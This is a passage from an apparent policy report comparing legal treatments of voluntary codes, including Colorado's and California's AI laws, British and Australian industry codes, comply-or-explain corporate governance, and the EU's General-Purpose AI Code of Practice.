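Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was more ambitious, requiring developers and users of "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A company that carried out the Act's specific duties, including risk assessments and notices, would have had the benefit of a rebuttable presumption that it had taken such care. Voluntary codes had a supporting role. A company could model its risk programme on NIST's framework or an international standard, and would then have had a defence if it found and fixed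 its own violation.

No court ever applied any of this. On 9 April 2026, xAI sued to block the Act as unconstitutional (Simpson, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). Two weeks later the federal government moved to join the case, its first intervention against a state AI law (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). The Justice Department argued that the Act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, both by making companies prevent unintentional differences between groups and by exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the Act while the court considered the matter.

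The legislature then replaced the Act before its start date of 30 June, so the original will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The replacement, signed on 14 May, drops the duty of reasonable care and the risk assessments. Companies must instead tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them, explain a bad outcome, and offer a human review where commercially reasonable. The presumption has no purpose without the duty. The heading of the enforcement section in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) lists a right to cure but no affirmative defence. Until 2030, a company will usually have 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, whether or not it follows a code.

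The replacement should take effect on 1 January 2027, but it may start late. The court order that paused enforcement also covered any law replacing the 2024 Act, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI had signalled a new motion, which could delay it. Meanwhile, Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) expects businesses to keep using voluntary frameworks as evidence of reasonable care, for instance in discrimination cases under other laws. But the state no longer promises any particular benefit for doing so.

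### Shields for privately certified AI

In Ohio and Texas, a court decides after the event whether a company followed a code. Some legislators have proposed settling the question beforehand by letting private organisations certify AI systems and protecting the developers of those systems from lawsuits.

The best-known proposal is California's SB 813. Under the March 2025 version, the attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify models and applications. If a certified system injured someone, its developer would have had a complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), the bill's sponsor, Fathom, proposed that companies volunteer to meet a heightened standard of care in return for some protection from liability.

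This approach has some merit. Negligence law requires developers to act reasonably but gives them few details until a jury reaches a verdict, often years later. A specialist certifier could set out in advance what good practice requires and update those requirements more often than a legislature would. Certification might also uncover a danger before anyone gets hurt, which a lawsuit almost never does.

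The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), an analysis of the March bill, nonetheless made a strong case against it. Liability compensates injured people and gives companies a reason to be careful, and immunity weakens both. The committee also noted that Fathom hoped to become a certifier itself, and believed that only a handful of organisations would qualify. The attorney general could not have changed a certifier's plan, and each certifier would have audited its own independence from the AI industry. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which seldom agree about lawsuits, both opposed the bill.

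The attorney general could have revoked a certifier's designation if a system it had certified caused significant harm. But this safeguard would not have helped the people already hurt, because the defence depended on whether the system was certified at the time of the injury. They could have been left without compensation, like the German patient who sued over her PIP breast implants.

The protection shrank as the bill advanced. By May 2025, certification would have created only a rebuttable presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). An injured person could have overcome that presumption with evidence of carelessness, though much of that evidence would have been in the developer's files. The bill stalled that year and returned in 2026 in a very different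 form.

Governor Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", or IVOs, which assess the risks of AI systems. No developer has to hire one. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

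That is close to what American negligence law already provided. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution. Judges have since generally treated industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, not proof of it. SB 813 probably ensures that a jury will hear about an audit, but it doesn't make the developer immune from liability.

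The final law also lets an IVO take payment from the company it assesses, at market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. This stops a company from paying more for a favourable result, but an auditor that hopes to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. A companion law, AB 1405, requires a state registry of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from covered work after that, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws.

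BSA, the software industry's trade association, opposed them. It argued in an August letter that legislators should decide whether and where independent verification is necessary before regulating the organisations that might do it. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* had similarly warned against settling too early who certifies good faith. Other industry groups, however, had resisted compulsory audits because AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards, according to a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). Each objection is reasonable alone, but a legislature that accepted both would have trouble starting, because requiring audits and preparing for auditors would each have to wait for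 the other.

Private verification has since found political support, but mostly without the legal shield that was originally meant to attract developers to it. In April 2026 Virginia's governor signed a bill that Fathom (2026) hailed as a first for the IVO idea, although the act only orders a legislative commission to study whether a framework is feasible. A draft federal bill released in June, the Great American AI Act, would have a federal centre license IVOs and require large developers to hire one twice a year. The Assembly committee's summary of the draft mentions no immunity in return.

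### British codes that reverse the burden of proof

Under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, prosecutors can use codes of practice to help prove that an employer broke the law. The Act sets broad duties, such as keeping workers safe so far as is reasonably practicable, and the national regulator approves codes that explain how to meet them. Under section 17, breaking an approved code is not itself an offence. But if an employer is on trial for breaching a duty and prosecutors prove that the employer departed from a relevant part of the code, the court treats that part of the breach as proved. The employer can still rebut this by satisfying the court that it complied with the law in some other way.

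The code on legionnaires' disease, for example, calls for a written scheme to control bacteria in water systems. If a hotel has no such scheme, it has to show that it controlled the bacteria equally well by another method. The prosecutor doesn't have to explain why schemes matter or what a competent hotel would have done. The regulator tells employers that following a code's advice is enough to comply with the law on the matters the code covers.

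In 2002, an outbreak of legionnaires' disease from the air conditioning at a council arts centre in Barrow-in-Furness killed seven people. The council had stopped paying for the water treatment that would have prevented it. It admitted breaking health and safety law, and a judge fined it £125,000. Guilty pleas are common in these prosecutions, which is one reason few reported judgments discuss section 17. The section applies only to criminal trials, but the codes also influence civil cases. In *Ellis v Bristol City Council* (2007), the Court of Appeal used an approved code to interpret the law on workplace floors, and a care worker who had slipped in a wet corridor won her claim for damages.

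In *Davies* (2002), the Court of Appeal considered the objection that a criminal defendant should not have to prove anything. The case concerned another section of the same Act, which makes employers prove that they did all that was reasonably practicable. The court upheld the rule, partly because the employer knows what precautions it took and the prosecutor often doesn't, and this reasoning also fits AI developers rather well.

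Nobody has isolated the codes' effect on safety. Employee deaths at work in Britain fell from 651 in 1974 to well under 150 a year recently, but mining and heavy industry also shrank. In a government-commissioned review in 2011, the risk researcher Ragnar Löfstedt supported keeping the codes but recommended that the regulator re-examine every one, partly to make them easier to use.

Britain has no approved code for developing AI models. If it had one that called for a safeguards report before release, a developer that broke the sample pledge would not automatically be guilty. The developer would have to convince a court that its safeguards met the legal duty without the report, and it would be no defence that the prosecutor had never seen its test results.

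### Australian codes that bind on signature

Australia's competition law lets the government write a voluntary industry code into regulations. A company may stay out, but once it gives formal notice that it will be bound, breaking the code is unlawful. It can later leave by giving notice.

The main test of this approach was the Food and Grocery Code of 2015, which governed how supermarkets treated their suppliers. The two largest chains, Coles and Woolworths, had drafted it with the food manufacturers' association after complaints that supermarkets were bullying suppliers, such as by demanding payments they had never agreed to. The code required written supply agreements and restricted practices such as changing an agreement retrospectively. Coles, Woolworths and Aldi signed in 2015, and the wholesaler Metcash joined later. An official review in 2018 recommended keeping the code voluntary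 but handling complaints better.

A second review, led by the economist and former minister Craig Emerson, reached the opposite conclusion in June 2024. All the large companies had signed, so a lack of signatures was not the trouble. Emerson found that the code was not effective for other reasons:

- The code carried no fines. The regulator could ask a court for an injunction and suppliers could claim damages, but a supermarket had little to fear from a routine breach.
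- Suppliers were afraid to complain, because a supermarket that accounted for much of their sales could stop stocking their products.
- Each supermarket appointed and paid the arbiter who heard complaints against it.
- Supermarkets could avoid several of the protections by writing exceptions into their supply agreements.

Emerson recommended a mandatory code for supermarkets with more than A$5 billion in annual revenue, and the government agreed. The new code took effect on 1 April 2025. The most serious breaches can now cost a company A$10 million or more, and suppliers have a confidential way to raise concerns with the regulator. It is too early to judge whether suppliers get better treatment.

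The government could perhaps have fixed the arbiters and the exceptions without making the code mandatory. Fines were harder to add to a voluntary code, because a company that can leave by giving notice may do so when the penalties become serious. The right to leave would also matter in AI. If the sample pledge were part of a prescribed code, a developer that had signed would break the law by releasing its high-risk model without a report. But a developer that expected this could withdraw first and release the model afterwards. Emerson's finding about frightened suppliers may apply less to AI, since outsiders can see for themselves whether a developer has published a report.

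### California's clause on federal standards

California's SB 53, which chiefly concerns developers' own safety frameworks, has a clause somewhat like the Australian scheme. Developers of frontier models must normally report a critical safety incident, such as losing control of a model that then injures someone, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), also lets the Office designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative. The federal document must contain reporting standards substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

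A developer that prefers the federal route declares this to the Office. California then treats it as complying with the state's incident-reporting rules to the extent it meets the federal ones. If it fails to meet a federal requirement, it violates California law. The developer can revoke its declaration, and the Office must withdraw the designation if the federal document no longer qualifies.

Federal guidance is often voluntary, so the words "guidance document" mean that this can make voluntary standards binding as well as avoid duplicate paperwork. Suppose a federal agency recommends that developers report incidents within ten days but attaches no penalty. The Office designates the guidance, and a developer declares that it will follow it but reports an incident on the twelfth day. The developer has broken California law, even though California's ordinary rule would have allowed a report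 on that day.

A developer might accept that risk to deal with one reporting system instead of two. California could stop receiving reports from that developer, since the federal document does not have to require any report to the state. The clause leaves SB 53's other duties in place, including those on safety frameworks. The 2026 White House accord would be a poor candidate for designation as it stands, because its controls do not require incident reports to the government.

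## Comply or explain and its record in corporate governance

Under comply or explain, a company that departs from a code answers mainly to its shareholders, whereas a British employer that ignores an approved safety code may have to justify itself to a criminal court. Britain introduced comply or explain in 1993 to improve board supervision of companies listed on the London Stock Exchange. Nearly every country that has since regulated corporate governance has copied it, as Luo and Salterio note in *Governance Quality in a “Comply or Explain” Governance Disclosure Regime* (2014).

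### Why the Cadbury Committee preferred disclosure

In May 1991 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee on the financial side of corporate governance, the way boards direct and control companies. Sir Adrian Cadbury, a former chairman of the chocolate company, led it. The sponsors worried that accounting standards were loose and that auditors competing for work found it hard to stand up to demanding boards. Two scandals soon made the subject urgent. Regulators closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International in July over massive fraud. After the publisher Robert Maxwell died in November, investigators found that he had taken hundreds of millions of pounds from his companies' pension funds.

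The Cadbury Committee's *Report of the Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* (1992) proposed a code of best practice. The stock exchange would require every listed British company to state whether it followed the code and to give reasons where it did not. The committee expected this to work better than a statute, which it argued would set only a minimum and make boards more likely to satisfy the wording and ignore the purpose. A code could describe what well-run companies already did, and shareholders could press the others to catch up. Smaller companies that couldn't yet meet every provision could explain why.

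The committee also warned that if companies did not support the code, legislation would probably follow, and legislators would then at least have tested rules to enforce. The plan therefore depended on shareholders reading the statements and on the possibility that the government would legislate. The committee believed that such a code would have drawn attention to some of the recent frauds sooner. Nobody can test that, and someone willing to raid a pension fund would probably also have lied in a compliance statement.

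### One provision, from the code to the shareholders' vote

The best-known provision concerns whether one person should be both chief executive and chair. The chief executive runs the company, and the chair runs the board that supervises the chief executive, so a person who holds both jobs is largely their own supervisor. The Cadbury Committee recommended separating the roles in principle, with a strong independent group on the board where a company combined them. Provision 9 of the current British code goes further by calling for two different people and a chair who is independent on appointment. It also advises against promoting a chief executive to chair.

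None of that is compulsory, but a listing rule, UKLR 6.6.6(6), requires a company that departs from a provision to disclose the departure and give its reasons, as Flockhart (2026) explains in *Corporate Reporting*. The rule doesn't require good reasons. In non-binding guidance, the FRC, which now writes the code, advises companies to describe the background, give a convincing rationale, deal with the risks and state whether and when they intend to comply. Shareholders have no duty to react to what a company discloses.

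Marks & Spencer tested the arrangement in March 2008, when it announced that its chief executive, Sir Stuart Rose, would become executive chairman. The retailer explained that it wanted to keep Rose until 2011 while it prepared a successor. It also appointed a deputy chairman from among its outside directors and promised to put Rose up for re-election every year. Transparency Matters' *Explaining rather complying can be good business for both investors and issuers* (2008) recorded that some investors credited Rose with the company's recovery and were content, while others, including the usually silent Legal & General, had concerns.

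In early July the company reported poor sales, and its shares lost about a quarter of their value in a day. At the annual meeting a week later, roughly a fifth of shareholders opposed Rose's re-election or abstained. The following year about 38% backed a resolution calling for an independent chair. It failed, but Marks & Spencer hired a new chief executive from outside in 2010, and an independent chairman took over in January 2011. The listing rule had required only an explanation. Pressure from shareholders, who never won a vote, brought about the changes over almost three years.

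### Enforcement in Britain, the Netherlands and Germany

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) enforces the listing rules and can censure or fine a company that omits its comply-or-explain statement or makes a false one. A weak explanation still satisfies the rules, however, and the FCA does not appear to have fined anyone for giving one. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) reviews companies' reports and publishes its criticisms, usually without naming the worst offenders.

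The European Union made comply or explain a legal duty in 2006. Directive 2006/46/EC requires listed companies to refer to a governance code and report how they apply it, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2011)164* (2011). The directive let each country choose its own code and means of enforcement.

The Netherlands already had a statutory duty. It came into force in 2004, shortly after a committee led by Morris Tabaksblat, a former chairman of Unilever, wrote the Dutch code. The code treated a company as compliant if its shareholders' meeting expressly approved its explanation for a departure. This was a sensible addition because it gave shareholders a chance to reject a bad explanation.

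Dutch shareholders can also go to the Enterprise Chamber, a specialist court in Amsterdam that can order an inquiry into a company and impose temporary measures. In 2005, after the Swedish group Tele2 had bought most of the telecoms company Versatel, minority shareholders objected to Versatel's plan to set aside the code's provisions on conflicts of interest. The court barred Versatel from doing so. Explaining a departure from the code may not be enough when the departure threatens the people the provision protects.

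Since 2002, section 161 of Germany's Stock Corporation Act has required the management board and supervisory board of every listed company to declare each year whether they have followed the recommendations of the German corporate governance code and whether they will follow them in future. At first the boards only had to list the recommendations they had not followed or would not follow. In 2009 parliament also required them to give reasons.

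That year the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, decided what happens when a declaration is false. The first case, in February, arose from a dispute between Deutsche Bank and the media owner Leo Kirch. In 2002 Rolf Breuer, then the bank's chief executive, had publicly doubted Kirch's creditworthiness. Kirch sued both the bank and Breuer, who had by then become chairman of its supervisory board. The bank declared that it followed the code, which recommended that the supervisory board tell the shareholders' meeting about its members' conflicts of interest and how it had dealt with them. The board's report did not mention Breuer's conflict.

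The court held that the declaration was false and annulled the shareholders' votes of "discharge", the annual resolutions in which German shareholders approve the conduct of the two boards. It reasoned that directors break the law if they know, or ought to know, that their declaration is wrong on a significant point, and that shareholders can't validly approve a serious breach they were never told about. The same applies if a declaration was true when made but later became false and the boards failed to correct it. The resolution is voidable, so it stands unless a shareholder challenges it in court in time.

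In September the court narrowed the rule in a case about the publisher Axel Springer. A false declaration makes a discharge voidable only if the missing information would have mattered to a shareholder deciding objectively how to vote. In 2018 the court narrowed it again, ruling that a false declaration does not invalidate the election of supervisory board members.

The remaining penalty is mild. A discharge does not release German directors from claims for damages, so losing one mainly means embarrassment and legal costs. But any shareholder can bring the challenge without persuading a regulator or a majority of other investors, so German boards have good reason to keep their declarations accurate. They have much less reason to explain departures well, because a weak explanation for an admitted departure does not make the declaration false.

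### How many companies adopt the code

Companies have followed the British code in large numbers. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, checked 245 non-financial companies from the FTSE 350, an index of large British firms, against eight provisions between December 1998 and June 2004. Companies complied in 84.7% of the 10,288 observations, and the rate rose from 76.7% in the first year to 91.4% in the last. The share of companies following all eight provisions rose from less than 10% in 1998 to 56% by 2004.

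Compliance rose most for the newest provisions. In 1998, only 35% of companies capped directors' notice periods at a year, which limits what shareholders pay to dismiss a failed executive. By 2004, 80% did. Ten years later, 94% of companies met every provision or all but one or two, according to a speech by the FRC's chairman reported in *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'* (Hinks, 2015).

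The FRC now examines the annual reports of 100 companies each year. Of these, 73 disclosed at least one departure in 2022, 63 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to the FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025). Much of the fall probably came from a single provision, which asked companies to align executives' pension contributions with those of other staff. Many companies needed several years to comply, and by 2025 only three in the sample still had to explain why they had not.

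The FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) reported that the figure rose to 39 in November 2026. The most common departures concerned the chair's independence, the chair's length of service and annual reviews of the board's performance. Some of the rise may be due to chance, because the FRC reviews different companies each year. These were also the first reports under a revised code. The FRC presented the increase as a healthy use of flexibility. It had also welcomed departures the year before, when there were fewer, so it is unclear how many it would consider too many.

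All these counts rely partly on what companies report about themselves. In an earlier review, the FRC found that an unexpectedly high number of companies claimed full compliance but could not demonstrate it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FRC report on improving comply or explain reporting* (2021). A company that wrongly claims full compliance looks better in the counts than one that admits a departure.

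### What companies write when they depart

The explanations have been much worse than the adoption rates. Arcot and colleagues sorted them by whether they contained specific, checkable facts about the company. Roughly two in ten departures from the code came with no explanation, six with a vague one and two with a specific one. Some companies gave their opinion of a departure but not the reason for it. The housebuilder Wilson Bowden had the same man as chairman and chief executive in 2001 and said only that this did not disadvantage the company or its shareholders. The news agency Reuters had not named a senior independent director in 1999 and said only that it considered one unnecessary.

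The record in continental Europe was no better. In 2009 the RiskMetrics Group, a firm that advised investors on risk and voting, led a study for the European Commission. Guberna's *Study on Monitoring and Enforcement Practices in Corporate Governance*, a summary from the Belgian directors' institute, says the study covered 270 listed companies in 18 member states. When companies departed from a governance code, they gave no adequate explanation in more than 60% of cases. Corporate Law and Governance's *Europe* (2009) reported that the researchers still found wide support for comply or explain among regulators and large investors. This suggests that neither group had been relying much on the explanations.

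In Canada, Salterio (2009) told the Ontario securities regulator that between 11% and 20% of companies on the Toronto exchange, depending on the subject, neither followed the recommended practice nor explained an alternative. On executive pay, 73% had a committee of only independent directors, 7% described another approach, and the remaining 20% didn't discuss the matter, although the rules required them to.

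British explanations may have improved since. A survey by the accountants Grant Thornton, quoted in *What constitutes an explanation under Comply or Explain* (2012), found that every FTSE 350 company that departed from the code gave some explanation, and that two thirds gave a meaningful amount of detail. But Grant Thornton and the academics used different tests, so it is unclear how much of the difference reflects improvement. In 2026 the FRC still found the quality of explanations inconsistent.

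The FRC's 2025 review includes examples of a weak explanation and a better one for departing from the code. The code recommends that an outsider help review the board's performance at least every three years. In the weak example, a company that had not done this wrote that it had used an anonymous questionnaire, which it thought would encourage honest answers. In the better example, the company explained that its board had changed repeatedly since the outside review fell due in 2021. It described what it had done each year instead and committed to deciding on the method for 2025. Unlike the first explanation, this gives investors facts they can check and a commitment they can ask about the next year.

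### How investors respond

Shareholders seem to give more weight to the share price than to a company's explanation for non-compliance, although they are supposed to punish bad explanations. In *Comply or Explain*, MacNeil and Li (2006) studied companies in the FTSE 100, Britain's largest listed firms, that had departed from the code year after year. They found what they called a prima facie link between share price performance and investors' tolerance of non-compliance. Investors apparently used returns as a shortcut because it is harder to judge whether an unusual board structure suits a company.

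The supermarket chain Morrisons is the clearest case in Arcot and colleagues' sample. It had no outside directors, departed from six of the eight provisions, and explained this poorly or not at all. Shareholders apparently didn't mind while it made money. Then it bought its rival Safeway in 2004 and issued its first profit warning, followed by three more. By July 2005 its shares had trailed the market by nearly 40%. It appointed its first outside director in March 2005 and four more by September, though they might have been most useful before the takeover.

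GlaxoSmithKline had the opposite experience. In its 2002 report, the drug company explained in detail that it kept executives on two years' notice because long contracts with restrictions on joining competitors helped protect its intellectual property. Arcot and colleagues counted this among the good explanations. But the chief executive could have received a payoff of more than £20 million under the contract, and in May 2003 a narrow majority of shareholders voted against the company's pay report. The vote was advisory, and British law had only just introduced it. The company later shortened the contracts.

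So investors left a company with almost no explanation alone and punished one with a careful explanation. Both reactions may have been reasonable. A high return is some evidence that a board is doing its job, and investors can object to an enormous payoff even when the case for it is well argued. But high returns are little evidence about risks that haven't yet materialised, which better supervision is meant to catch.

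### Effects on conduct and company value

A company can adopt a provision on paper without changing how it behaves, so adoption rates alone don't show whether the code changed anything. The best evidence that it did comes from Jay Dahya, John McConnell and Nickolaos Travlos, who studied several hundred British companies before and after the Cadbury report. After 1992, boards became more likely to replace a chief executive whose company performed badly, and the change was concentrated in companies that had adopted the code's main recommendations. But companies chose whether and when to adopt, so boards already inclined to be tougher may have adopted sooner.

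Bakke and colleagues (2026) found an effect using a better comparison. Canada introduced a comply-or-explain rule on women directors at the end of 2014, without requiring companies to appoint any. The proportion of women on boards then rose by 38% relative to control groups. This is a relative increase, so a share of 10% would become about 14%. Investors also used the disclosures, increasingly engaging with companies and voting against boards with few women. The rule allowed companies to justify a shortage of women instead of appointing more, and those with less access to female candidates often did so.

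Codes may not deserve all the credit for separating the roles of chair and chief executive. The United States has no national code recommending separation, yet the share of its largest companies with one person in both roles fell from about three quarters in the mid-2000s to about two in five by 2024. Britain moved earlier and much further, so its code probably helped, but investor opinion was shifting towards separation in both countries. Researchers have never found that separating the roles has a consistent effect on company performance.

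The evidence on company value is more tentative. Arcot and colleagues compared two imaginary portfolios of British companies. The first held companies that followed the whole code or gave specific explanations for departing from it, and the second held companies that departed with vague explanations or none. The first earned about 5% more a year, and the gap exceeded 12% after adjustment for company size and share price relative to book value. Such a large gap warrants some scepticism. The adjustment didn't account for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising for a while. The sample also came from companies in the index at the end of 2003, so it missed those that had failed or shrunk before then.

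If the gap in returns was real, investors had not recognized vague explanations as a warning sign. Otherwise they would have sold early their shares in the companies that gave such explanations, and the later gap would have disappeared.

Luo and Salterio scored companies on Canada's 47 recommended practices, giving one point for adopting a practice, two for explaining an alternative that served the same purpose, and none for doing neither. Companies with higher scores tended to have a higher market value relative to their assets and, more weakly, higher returns on shareholders' equity. These links weakened or vanished when adoption was scored in the conventional way. The results fit the theory that companies benefit from adapting the code to their circumstances, but they also fit the simpler possibility that well-managed companies are worth more and write better explanations.

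### Whether the flexibility is worth keeping

According to Hinks, Sir Win Bischoff, the FRC's chairman in 2015, argued that comply or explain could support more demanding standards than hard rules could. The argument has some merit, because a law has to suit every company it covers or include exceptions, whereas a code can set a higher standard and let the companies it doesn't suit explain why. Luo and Salterio found that fewer than 7% of the Canadian companies they studied adopted all 47 practices, while about 45% adopted between 42 and 46. Independence of the chair was the practice companies most often departed from and most often explained. Canada has a limited supply of qualified directors, so a strict rule might have filled some boards with independent people who knew little about the business.

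A code can also improve through use, since its drafters can revise it without waiting for parliament, but this can be slow. In 1992 the Cadbury Committee recommended that directors report on the effectiveness of their internal financial controls. Boards were reluctant to vouch for effectiveness, and for decades the code generally asked them only to report that they had reviewed their controls. A new provision that calls for boards to declare whether their material controls were effective applies to financial years from January 2026, 34 years after the committee's recommendation. In the latest sample, 92 of 100 companies reported that they were preparing for it.

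The main evidence against flexibility is how few companies use it well. In Arcot and colleagues' data, a company typically repeated the same poor explanation every year until it switched to full compliance. They found only one case in which a company stopped following a provision and gave a specific reason that wasn't purely temporary. If circumstances called for different arrangements at different times, there should have been many more such cases. Investors are partly responsible, because some prefer full compliance to an arrangement that suits the company, a concern Flockhart also mentions, and a board that expects investors to ignore its reasons has little incentive to spend time on them.

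Critics disagree about the remedy. Cheffins and Reddy (2022), in *Thirty Years and Done*, would abolish both the British code and comply or explain, arguing that much of the code's content is now irrelevant while the demands for disclosure and compliance have grown. MacNeil and Li concluded that the benefits of flexibility were overstated and that company law could absorb the code. Arcot and colleagues' narrower proposal fits their evidence better. They suggested Britain could make two provisions on outside directors compulsory, since at least 95% of companies already followed them and the rest were more likely to give no explanation than a specific one. They saw more value in keeping the choice where many companies had good reasons to depart from a provision, as with naming a senior independent director.

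### The American limit

A US attempt to use comply or explain failed because the regulator lacked authority over the subject. The Nasdaq stock exchange proposed a board diversity rule in 2020, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved it in 2021 (Dhir, Kaplan and Robles, *Corporate Governance and Gender Equality*, 2023). Most companies on the exchange would have had to appoint at least two diverse directors, normally one woman and one person who was LGBTQ or from a racial minority, or explain why they had not. Companies also had to publish statistics on their directors. Nasdaq promised not to judge the merits of any explanation, so a company could have complied with a single sentence disagreeing with the goal.

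Two conservative groups challenged the SEC's approval of Nasdaq's board diversity rule. On 11 December 2024 the federal appeals court in New Orleans struck the rule down by nine votes to eight. The majority held that an exchange's rule must relate to the purposes of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, such as preventing fraud and manipulation and keeping markets fair, and that board diversity was too remote from those purposes. The option to explain did not change the result, because the SEC needed authority to approve the disclosure duty as well as the target. The dissenting judges thought a private exchange could set disclosure terms that many investors wanted. Nasdaq did not appeal.

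The court objected to the rule's subject but did not outlaw comply or explain. Congress has used the approach itself. Since 2002, American law has required listed companies to disclose whether they have a code of ethics for senior financial officers and, if not, why not. An exchange that wanted a similar rule on AI safety would have to connect it to the 1934 Act or ask Congress for a new law. A rule about risks that could cost shareholders money would probably do better than one about harm to the general public.

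### Who has to read the explanations

Comply or explain depends on readers who have both the power and a reason to penalize a company. For the British pension provision, that reader was the Investment Association, whose members manage a large share of the money invested in British companies. It warned that its voting service would flag companies without a credible plan to align executives' pensions with those of the workforce by the end of 2022. The threat was credible because pension contributions are easy to compare and investors were paying for them, and most companies changed their contracts.

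Glass Lewis' *United Kingdom Proxy Season Review 2026* reported that a third of companies in the FTSE 250, the tier below the FTSE 100, had missed a voluntary target of 40% women on their boards. Glass Lewis, which advises investors how to vote, was selective in its response, recommending votes against the company in 18 cases, a small minority of those that fell short.

The sample pledge would first need a code behind it, because comply or explain does not apply to promises a company makes only to itself and the public. Suppose a code for AI developers called for a safeguards report before the release of any high-risk model, and a stock exchange required listed developers to comply or explain. The developer could still release its model without the report, but it would have to disclose this in its next annual report, perhaps ten months later, and give a reason, such as a wish to keep details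 of its safeguards from attackers. Under a rule like Germany's, the disclosure would come sooner, because the developer would have declared in advance that it would follow the provision and would have to correct that declaration once it decided not to.

Shareholders would often be poor judges of the explanation. An early release may earn them money while people outside the company bear much of the danger, so shareholders might object only if they feared a lawsuit or a collapse in the share price. A developer with no listed shares would escape the rule. An insurer that could raise the developer's premium, or a government department that could cancel its contract, would have a stronger motive to read the explanation closely. The European Union has given a similar job to a regulator, the AI Office. Developers that have not signed the EU code have to explain to the office how else they meet the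 law.

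## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their legal duties under the AI Act. Those duties apply even to developers that don't sign the code. Since August 2025, the Act has set rules for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. These companies must document their models and have a copyright policy, and those with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce severe risks. A company that doesn't follow the code has to explain to the AI Office how else it complies.

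### Who wrote the code

The Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose AI models, because few politicians had thought about them before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A year later, France, Germany and Italy circulated an informal paper that opposed "un-tested norms" for these models and called instead for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The final negotiations produced something close to this. The Act imposes broad duties, and a voluntary code supplies the details until a harmonised standard is ready.

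In July 2024, the AI Office invited people to take part in drafting the code. It received 427 responses to its first consultation, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting in September, almost all of them online. Participants could comment on drafts but did not vote on them. Thirteen unpaid experts, most of them computer scientists or researchers in AI governance, chaired the working groups and wrote the text. They published three drafts and finished the code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

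That was still much faster than the official standards bodies, which usually take years. CEN and CENELEC seek consensus, whereas the thirteen experts could keep a rule that most participants disliked. The model developers had their own workshops with the experts, while everyone else mostly had to submit written comments or hope to speak at one of four large meetings. The separate workshops are defensible, since only the developers can sign the code and they know their models best, but they gave the companies under supervision better access to the people writing the rules.

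### What the three chapters require

The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two are for every provider of a general-purpose model. The third is relevant only to the few companies whose models pose "systemic risk", according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 basic calculations, and the Commission can also classify other models as posing it.

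A company that follows the transparency chapter fills in a standard form for each model, with details such as its size, training data and energy use. It keeps the form ready for the AI Office and gives some of the information to businesses that build products on the model. Under the copyright chapter, a company's web crawlers must obey machine-readable signals from sites that don't want their content collected, and must not bypass paywalls. Separately, the Act requires every provider, whether or not it has signed the code, to publish a summary of its training data using a Commission template.

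The much longer safety and security chapter commits each signatory to writing a safety framework and deciding in advance how much risk it will accept. The signatory tests each model for four kinds of danger: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also has to secure the model against theft and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators. By the time the model goes on sale in the EU, the signatory normally gives the AI Office a report on the model, its risks and its safeguards.

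The chapter sets deadlines for a company's first report of a serious incident involving its model: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These deadlines are among the few parts of the chapter that an outsider could check by comparing dates. Much of the rest depends on judgement, since each company sets its own limits for acceptable risk and has to justify them. In this respect the code resembles the EU's quality management standard more than the toy standard with its pull test and cylinder.

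### Whether following the code creates a presumption of conformity

Commentators often write that a company following the code gets a presumption of conformity. The relevant text is in Article 53(4) of the Act, and Article 55(2) repeats it for models with systemic risk. It has three parts:

- Until a harmonised standard is published, providers may rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance".
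- Complying with a harmonised standard "grants providers the presumption of conformity", as far as the standard covers the duties.
- Providers that follow neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission will assess.

The legislators used the word "presumption" for standards but not in the preceding sentence, which covers codes. The omission seems deliberate.

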